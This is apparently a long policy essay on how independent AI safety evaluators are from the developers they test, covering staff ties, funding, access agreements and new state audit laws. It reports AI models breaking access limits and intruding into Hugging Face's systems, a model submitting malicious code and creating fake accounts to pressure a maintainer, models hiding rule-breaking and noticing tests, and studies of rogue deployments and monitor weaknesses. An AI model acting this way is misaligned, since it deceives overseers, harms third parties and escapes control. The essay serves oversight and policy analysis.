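An evaluator that pays less than developers will also find it harder to keep its staff. Suppose a tester earns $300,000 and could earn $900,000 at a developer. Staying means giving up $600,000 a year, so even someone with strong principles may start to think about leaving. Higher donations would help METR grow and, by allowing higher pay, would also make its staff less interested in jobs at the companies they evaluate.

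### Friends, spouses and a small community

Some ties between evaluators and AI developers are personal. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano, who had since joined the OpenAI foundation's board. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended.

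That reply addresses the specific concern that an investigator was married to an OpenAI board member while examining the company, but not the wider concern that developers, evaluators and their donors belong to the same social circle. An evaluator may have to defend a harsh report to friends who work at the developer. People who spend most of their time together may also develop the same blind spots.

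Several people in the field told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that former developer employees are well suited to evaluating models. Other regulated industries have similar arrangements; the US Treasury and the SEC, for example, hire people from Wall Street because they understand finance. Defenders add that critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of inferring misconduct from personal connections.

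Bak-Coleman answers that independence is partly a matter of public trust. In its own conflict policy, METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew of them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field by asking how people would feel if BP and Shell's investors funded charities, the charities funded organisations that inspected oil companies, and staff moved freely among all three.

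Most people would probably be suspicious of similar ties in the oil industry, so the comparison is a good argument for wider disclosure. It is a weaker argument that the findings are wrong. People would expect oil industry money to favour oil companies, whereas many donors in AI evaluation fear what AI companies are building. That fear could bias a report against a developer, while friendship with the developer's staff could bias it in the developer's favour, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

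Testing for an effect would require comparing evaluators with different ties. If former OpenAI employees judged OpenAI's models more leniently than their colleagues did, but judged other developers' models as their colleagues did, that would be evidence of favouritism. The study of credit analysts who left for companies they had rated used a similar comparison. AI evaluators usually publish one conclusion from the whole team, so readers can't see any such difference. Teams could record each member's judgment before discussing it and let an outside researcher analyse the records.

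### Judging a framework that the evaluator helped to design

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with developers on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, and asks people not to say that METR audited either model. METR's priority was developing the science of evaluation for others to use.

METR prototyped the safety policies that many developers now use to tie their safeguards to their models' measured abilities. It also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are adequate.

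METR's involvement gives it useful knowledge of what the policies were meant to achieve. It can also criticise how a developer applies its policy without criticising the basic idea behind such policies. Suppose a developer promises stronger security once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and then reports a score of 45 percent. METR could find that the developer gave the model too little time and that the correct score was 60 percent. But if half was the wrong threshold, or the tasks left out the most dangerous kind of attack, the error would be in the framework, and an organisation that had helped to promote such frameworks might be slower to say so.

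Apollo's research with OpenAI raises a similar issue. In 2025 the two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. The training reduced these actions by a factor of about 30 in their tests. They also reported that the models had become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which might explain part of the improvement. This disclosure suggests that joint research can report unfavourable results, but Apollo should still not be the only organisation to judge whether the training works.

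Recusal could help in this case if Apollo had enough staff who had not worked on the method, but they would still be judging their employer's research. Asking another evaluator would be better, and OpenAI's use of four assessors makes this possible if at least one of them has the skill and permission to examine the same training.

Some critics object to evaluation itself. They argue that developers should have to prove a model is safe, but evaluation lets them continue until somebody proves it is dangerous. They also think evaluation draws money and attention away from campaigns for binding laws. Defenders reply that most countries allow new products unless lawmakers restrict them, so evaluators did not create this burden of proof. They add that a law restricting dangerous models would also need people who know how to test them.

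This is mostly a disagreement about policy, because the critics' argument would apply equally to an evaluator with no donors, friends or former colleagues in the industry. But the critics do identify something that a shared agenda can hide. If nearly everyone qualified to evaluate models made their career in evaluation, few of them will have much reason to ask whether it is the best approach.

### Which risks get attention

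Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluators' connections could weaken political support for their work. Many evaluators have the same funders as policy organisations that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents can therefore say that the policy organisations are lobbying for the evaluators' income. Leicht cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually dealt with the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost a good deal of support because of it.

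Leicht also thinks that evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic results. A headline about a model that can deceive its makers attracts attention whether the deception occurs in 1 percent of tests or 50 percent, so evaluators have less reason to measure how often it would occur in normal use. Developers may benefit too, because evidence that a model can plan and deceive also suggests that it is powerful. A developer can encourage such findings by deciding which evaluators get access and which results go into the system card. If Leicht is right, an alarming report does not necessarily show that the evaluator is independent.

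Leicht proposes separating organisations that perform evaluations from those that campaign for them. Companies with less commitment to a cause would do the testing, and governments or civil society groups would decide what to test. Accenture fits the first half quite well but not the second, because Anthropic, the company under evaluation, hired and pays it. Using a commercial firm instead of evaluators with ideological ties may therefore exchange one source of bias for another.

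Kalkar and colleagues are also concerned about the field's focus on catastrophic risks, arguing that evaluators concentrate on what the most advanced models can do and pay too little attention to how businesses and public bodies use AI. A model that screens job applicants may need an independent check even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. Kalkar and colleagues would let lawmakers set the criteria for which risks require evaluation and have evaluators apply them, so that evaluators' own beliefs would have less influence over what they examine.

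Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in this debate, since two of them work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI and could gain business from a wider remit. So does Eric Syphard, who told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. He is head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Their criticisms may still be right, and anyone who knows enough to criticise AI evaluation in detail probably works in it.

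Researchers could use the study of 75 system cards to investigate whether funding affects which risks evaluators study. They could sort the 519 evaluations by subject and check whether evaluators with the same donors study the same risks more often than other evaluators do. A link would not prove that donors had imposed their priorities, because they may choose organisations that already share them. It would still show which risks might no longer be tested if a few donors changed their priorities.

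## Access to models at the developer's discretion

For its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), METR investigated whether the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

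METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company could veto the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

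### What METR conceded for access

The companies could drop out silently, and they could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without a note to readers.

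METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Applying the same standard to flattering claims would make the report more cautious without favouring anyone, but keeping weak flattering claims would make the companies look better than they should. An evaluator could check for this bias by recording the claims it cut and counting how many were flattering and how many were unflattering.

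METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably helped keep all four in the exercise, because a company that expected to come last could have left. But a business choosing between two developers could not learn which controlled its agents better, and a developer with weak monitoring faced less pressure to catch up.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the concessions it describes affected details and comparisons more than the central finding. But METR is not well placed to measure the whole effect, because people can underestimate their own bias, as the agents in the valuation experiments did.

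### Criticism from evaluators that still needed access

Evaluators that depend on access do publish criticism. METR reviewed the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

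Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

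METR published two versions of this review and recommended the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. The second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have learned how weak the original argument was.

The review is good evidence that METR will criticise a developer's reasoning, but weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that could delay a release, because Anthropic could improve its survey and keep the same verdict.

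The UK AI Security Institute made a more damaging disclosure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). It reported that during a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The episode also reflected badly on the institute, which had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

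The institute showed some candour in publishing this incident, but it has a public budget, and the project's maintainer could have revealed the incident anyway. Hiding something outsiders may discover is riskier than softening a borderline finding about a model nobody else has seen.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November report on the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report still raised concern about how close the leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

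### From confidential tests to embedded evaluators

The terms evaluators work under have improved a good deal since the first tests. The METR staff who tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. METR says they also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. They could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

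In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved the assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. An accuracy check can catch mistakes, but when a finding depends on judgment, it also lets the company dispute the conclusion before it is published.

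The contract excerpts treated trade secrets, the assessor's own results from unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An assessor who signed could not freely tell readers which restrictions it had accepted. OpenAI offered to compensate every assessor, in money or free model use, and never made payment depend on the results. This addressed one financial incentive, but OpenAI still controlled both access and publication.

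During internal testing, OpenAI's models evaded limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that became public in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research then called for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

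By then, METR had tried working inside developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such engagements. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

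The OpenAI investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A developer probably has the most to gain from an outside investigation just after a serious incident, so these limits suggest that it can keep a lot of control even then.

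In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. On 12 September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in mid-October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

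That fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who spends months inside one company can't forget what they learned before visiting the next. But another person told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, an evaluator might discover that a developer's trade-secret training method teaches a model to hide its reasoning. The method would be the main evidence for the finding, so if the developer redacted it, readers would see an alarming claim with little support.

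The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered a whole evaluation organisation, it could make the organisation more dependent on the developer, because a harsh report would put all of its access at risk instead of only part. A ban on individual staff would do less harm, because the organisation could still place different people at different companies.

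OpenAI had already published some of its own terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for assessors. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but without a fixed deadline, a developer could hold back bad news by fixing the problem slowly.

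### Three dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, a dispute arose over how OpenAI's staff had communicated with METR. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

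Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. The two could be partly compatible, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule while doing it. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to judge.

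Whoever is right, employees who saw three colleagues dismissed may tell METR less in future evaluations, even about matters they are free to discuss. METR would then learn less even with the same formal access, and replacing its staff would not help. Developers and evaluators could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before each assessment, on what employees may tell the evaluator.

### OpenAI's November agreements

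On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described assessments of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, and set out protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

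The four organisations have different assignments. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs in internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

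METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

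Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. They will publish some findings, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although another possible offer might still influence it. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an outside check.

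Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the work, but it covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space.

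OpenAI must also approve each embedded Transluce employee and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has good reasons to check people who will see its secrets, but this lets the company under evaluation apply a case-level conflict rule to its evaluators. OpenAI could use the rule to exclude someone with shares in a rival, which would protect the assessment, or someone known for criticising OpenAI, which might weaken it. Transluce could limit this risk by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reasons.

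### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face incident involved models that OpenAI was testing internally, so a public report limited to released models could leave out the most worrying evidence.

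The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. An alert committee could make OpenAI respond to a finding that the public never sees. But outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it does, and the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, not an outside regulator.

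Apollo has similar rights. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the earlier contract excerpts, which made the terms of the agreement confidential. Apollo calls its right to describe its working conditions "meta-transparency" and says it was an essential part of the deal.

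Apollo faces stricter limits on publishing information from conversations with employees. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, a process called attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declined, Mowshowitz reports, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

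Attestation has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should not publish gossip. The restriction on who can talk to Apollo may be a bigger problem. NPR reported that OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Under this rule, an employee could not raise a concern privately, and the October dismissals may make employees more reluctant to raise one openly.

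Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might notice a problem nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the list. It also said that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

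### How the agreements compare with evaluators' principles

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published detailed recommendations for embedded assessments. They want assessors to have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. The table compares their main recommendations with what Apollo and Transluce have agreed.

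| Term | Recommendation | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Requests for more access | The developer agrees unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares | OpenAI decides; Transluce will publish its requests and the outcomes |
| Conversations with staff | The same access as employees doing similar work | An approved list for Apollo, with OpenAI involved in other substantive conversations |
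| Public reports | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo, one from Transluce |
| Redactions | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | Confidential information for Apollo; intellectual property and other non-public information for Transluce |
| Unresolved concerns | The board or another oversight body | The Safety and Security Committee for Transluce |

The agreements follow the recommendations most closely on editorial control and least closely on access. Access matters because even an evaluator with full editorial control can only write about what it has seen. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

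Before the pilot, Apollo Research had called for access equivalent to an employee's. On 30 September, it published a framework centred on testing specific claims and reporting the results publicly. The pilot follows that format, with four claims and two public reports, but Apollo says the terms fall below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", in the words of Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

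Apollo's decision to go ahead is unsurprising for an evaluator that can't get access elsewhere. It is also defensible, because a limited assessment may find something useful and lead to a better one. Apollo did not hide the shortcomings from readers. But if every evaluator accepts terms below its own standards, developers have little reason to offer better ones. Evaluators could strengthen their position by agreeing on a few terms that none of them would give up, which was one aim of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

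METR's principles are less specific. It has long argued that outside evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access, and after the *Frontier Risk Report* it called for clearer standards on what developers must disclose to the assessor and the public. The November agreements are formal, but they guarantee little beyond the pilots. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating access for the second assessment while writing its report on the first, a kind of pressure that is structural under the replacement test.

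### Control of the infrastructure

An evaluator also needs computing, data and funding, and whoever supplies them may be able to withdraw them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority. The latter is controlling the computing, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs, and setting the terms for their use.

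The study used public documents to classify who held each kind of authority. An evaluator had infrastructure authority if it controlled its resources for the funded period and no provider could withdraw them at will. The study therefore classified charitable grants as under the evaluator's control and free credits from a provider as partly under its control. By this rule, METR would control its grants but only partly control its free tokens.

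Adan and colleagues began with more than 200 sources and selected 12 evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions, users or settings. Ten tested models or benchmarks, and two reviewed existing evaluation frameworks or evidence. They also classified the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. This helped them check whether the pattern reflected a shortage of resources in Africa or the way organisations divide up shared evaluations.

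In the African projects, evaluators who had authority over design but not infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The joint tests had a similar division of work, in which the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks. In a 2025 exercise it built tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff were credited as co-authors, but no document shows that it ran any of the models.

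The finding about independence follows partly from how the study defines it. Adan and colleagues assess independence partly by asking whether evaluators can continue their work across model releases and test a model aggressively without risking their access. An evaluator that relies on resources its provider can withdraw will almost inevitably do badly on those questions. The study is therefore better evidence of how often evaluators lack control than of whether that lack of control changes their findings. The sample is also small, and an institute may have run models without anyone recording it.

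The distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority is still useful for understanding OpenAI's agreements. METR has a good deal of design authority within one training run, since it can choose what to look for and how. OpenAI has the infrastructure authority, because METR needs OpenAI's models, records and permission to do this work. A binding commitment from OpenAI to provide access to the next run would change that, but a larger grant or more freedom for METR to design tests would not.

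The classification may overstate how independent grants make an evaluator. An evaluator controls a two-year grant for two years, but its staff may already be thinking about the next application. A foundation that might not renew a grant can therefore create some of the same pressure as a developer that might not renew access, although the evaluator can look for another foundation.

### Reports that readers never see

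All these cases became public because somebody chose to describe them. If an evaluator softens a sentence before sending anyone a draft, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with. They know about the unflattering claims METR left out only because METR volunteered that it had omitted them. A less candid evaluator that made the same concessions would look more independent than METR, because its report would not mention them.

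Evaluations that never begin are even harder to study. A developer may refuse a request, or an evaluator may not make one because it expects a refusal. Similarly, METR's silent exit option means readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined the exercise and then withdrew.

Suppose a developer takes part in ten evaluations, five of which are heading for unfavourable conclusions, and quietly withdraws from four of those five. The public will see six reports, five of them favourable. A researcher who checked all six and found them accurate could still conclude that the developer did well in 83 percent of its evaluations, when the correct figure was 50 percent.

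Published criticism does not solve this problem. METR's review shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic's argument and that Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. The review does not show how many harsher criticisms of Anthropic or other developers an evaluator has considered and dropped.

Evaluators could disclose some of the missing decisions. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, and other evaluators could publish yearly totals of the assessments they proposed, started and abandoned. Evaluators could also give a dated draft to a trusted third party before the developer sees it, so that someone could later check what changed after the developer commented. The draft would not reveal self-censorship during the writing. To detect that, researchers would have to compare reports on the same model from several evaluators, some of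 whom were guaranteed future access before they started.

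## Laws and proposals for separating evaluators from developers

Developers can set the terms of access largely because outside evaluation is voluntary. In 2026 Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on outside evaluation, and members of Congress proposed others. Of these states, only Illinois will require developers to undergo an audit and give auditors a right to see their records, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor.

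### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first US law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York make developers publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, but do not require an audit.

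The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks.

Kalkar and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring auditors to be "financially independent", but its wording is narrower. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act doesn't define. Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, so it is uncertain whether Accenture could audit Anthropic. The Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. An auditor could therefore earn all its income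 from one developer and hope for the same contract next year. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a fixed term.

The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. The developer may ban copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions address much of the concern about leaks without letting the developer withhold evidence.

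But the right covers "materials" and does not mention conversations with staff. The Act also protects safety employees who tell the state, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about serious dangers, but it does not list the outside auditor among the people they may tell. An engineer who told the auditor that someone had switched off a safety monitor might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general.

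The Act creates no private right to sue, so an auditor could not use it to take a developer to court for refusing a document. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for audit failures, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The Act lists failure to have the required audit as a violation but does not separately list refusing the auditor a document, so a court might have to decide whether an audit with a large gap in its evidence met the requirement.

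Under the Act, developers still set much of the research agenda. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it. An auditor could correctly report that a developer had complied with a threshold that was far too high. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room for wider criticism, but doesn't have to test any models.

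Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it cannot hide an unfavourable audit. The Act lets the developer redact trade secrets and security information, even from the copy that state officials can request. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside bodies approved to assess AI systems. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the approval criteria. Developers do not have to use an IVO, but those that do may pay it directly at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

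The agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. This criterion could do more about structural dependence than anything in the Illinois Act. An evaluator is arguably operationally dependent if it can work only on a developer's computers, with permission that the developer can withdraw. The agency could interpret the phrase narrowly, to mean shared managers or offices. Under a broad interpretation, few current evaluators of unreleased models would qualify unless developers gave them binding promises of access. The agency could reasonably ask for such promises, because the law mentions "contractual safeguards" as one way to maintain independence.

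Developers will also help shape the criteria, because the agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how developers build and test models, and competitors may catch each other's attempts to weaken a rule. But competitors also share an interest in standards that all of them can easily meet.

Under an earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, had "hopes of becoming" a certifier. The final law drops the presumption and treats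 an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The second law, AB 1405, concentrates on auditors' staff and business ties. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law must register with the state. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several rules for registered auditors:

- They may not audit a company if they have a tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
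- They may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a substantial role in the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- They may not audit a system or control that they helped to design or run for the company.

The ban on job talks would have covered the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if the assessment had been an audit under this law. The last rule deals with part of the research agenda. If Goodfire helped build OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, it could not audit that system. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

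Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had backed amendments to "further restrict the revolving door", but the ban was later removed. An auditor can now start job talks with a company as soon as the audit ends. This is a loss, because the ban was narrow and applied to the jobs most likely to influence an auditor. Kempf's findings on credit analysts are evidence against broad bans on leaving for industry, but not against this one.

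AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, although they must report material gaps in the evidence available to them. It covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law, so most voluntary tests of unreleased models would probably fall outside it.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will let evaluators define acceptable risk themselves. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 and approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each applicant must say which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk. Developers may choose whether to seek verification.

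A verified developer can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for an injury or property damage caused by the model. It loses this advantage if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction. The developer can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

With up to five IVOs, each using its own definition of acceptable risk, a developer could choose the most lenient. The department can reduce this danger by rejecting weak standards when IVOs apply. It can also suspend an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. The department can do this only after harm has occurred, and the sanction will rarely apply to catastrophic risks. The Act does not specify who pays the IVOs or give them a right to any evidence.

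The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. Developers may have used it very little by then, so the department may learn more about demand for verification than about its accuracy.

| State law | Staff | Money | Access | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor reports its staff's conflicts | Developer chooses and pays; neither may have a financial interest in the other | Right to reasonably necessary materials | Auditor checks the developer's own framework |
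| California SB 813 | IVO manages its own conflicts under state criteria | Company may pay market rates | No right | State sets criteria with help from AI companies' engineers |
| California AB 1405 | 12-month bar on auditing a recent employer's work; no job talks during an audit | Reasonable fees allowed | No right, but the auditor must report gaps | Auditors may not review their own work |
| Connecticut pilot | Applicant submits its own conflict policy | Not specified | No right | IVO proposes the risks and acceptable levels |

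### Federal bills and European rules

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, which was introduced in Congress in July 2026 and has not become law, would go further than any of the state laws. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to have an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. This would stop developers from refusing all outside testing, and licensing could exclude incompetent or heavily conflicted evaluators. But Gujarat's regulator also certified its pollution auditors, and they still filed false reports about the plants that chose and paid them. Much would therefore depend on who chose each developer's IVO.

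A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would meet one of the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but it would also make it harder for victims to sue evaluators for careless work. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply through a federal law with equivalent audits.

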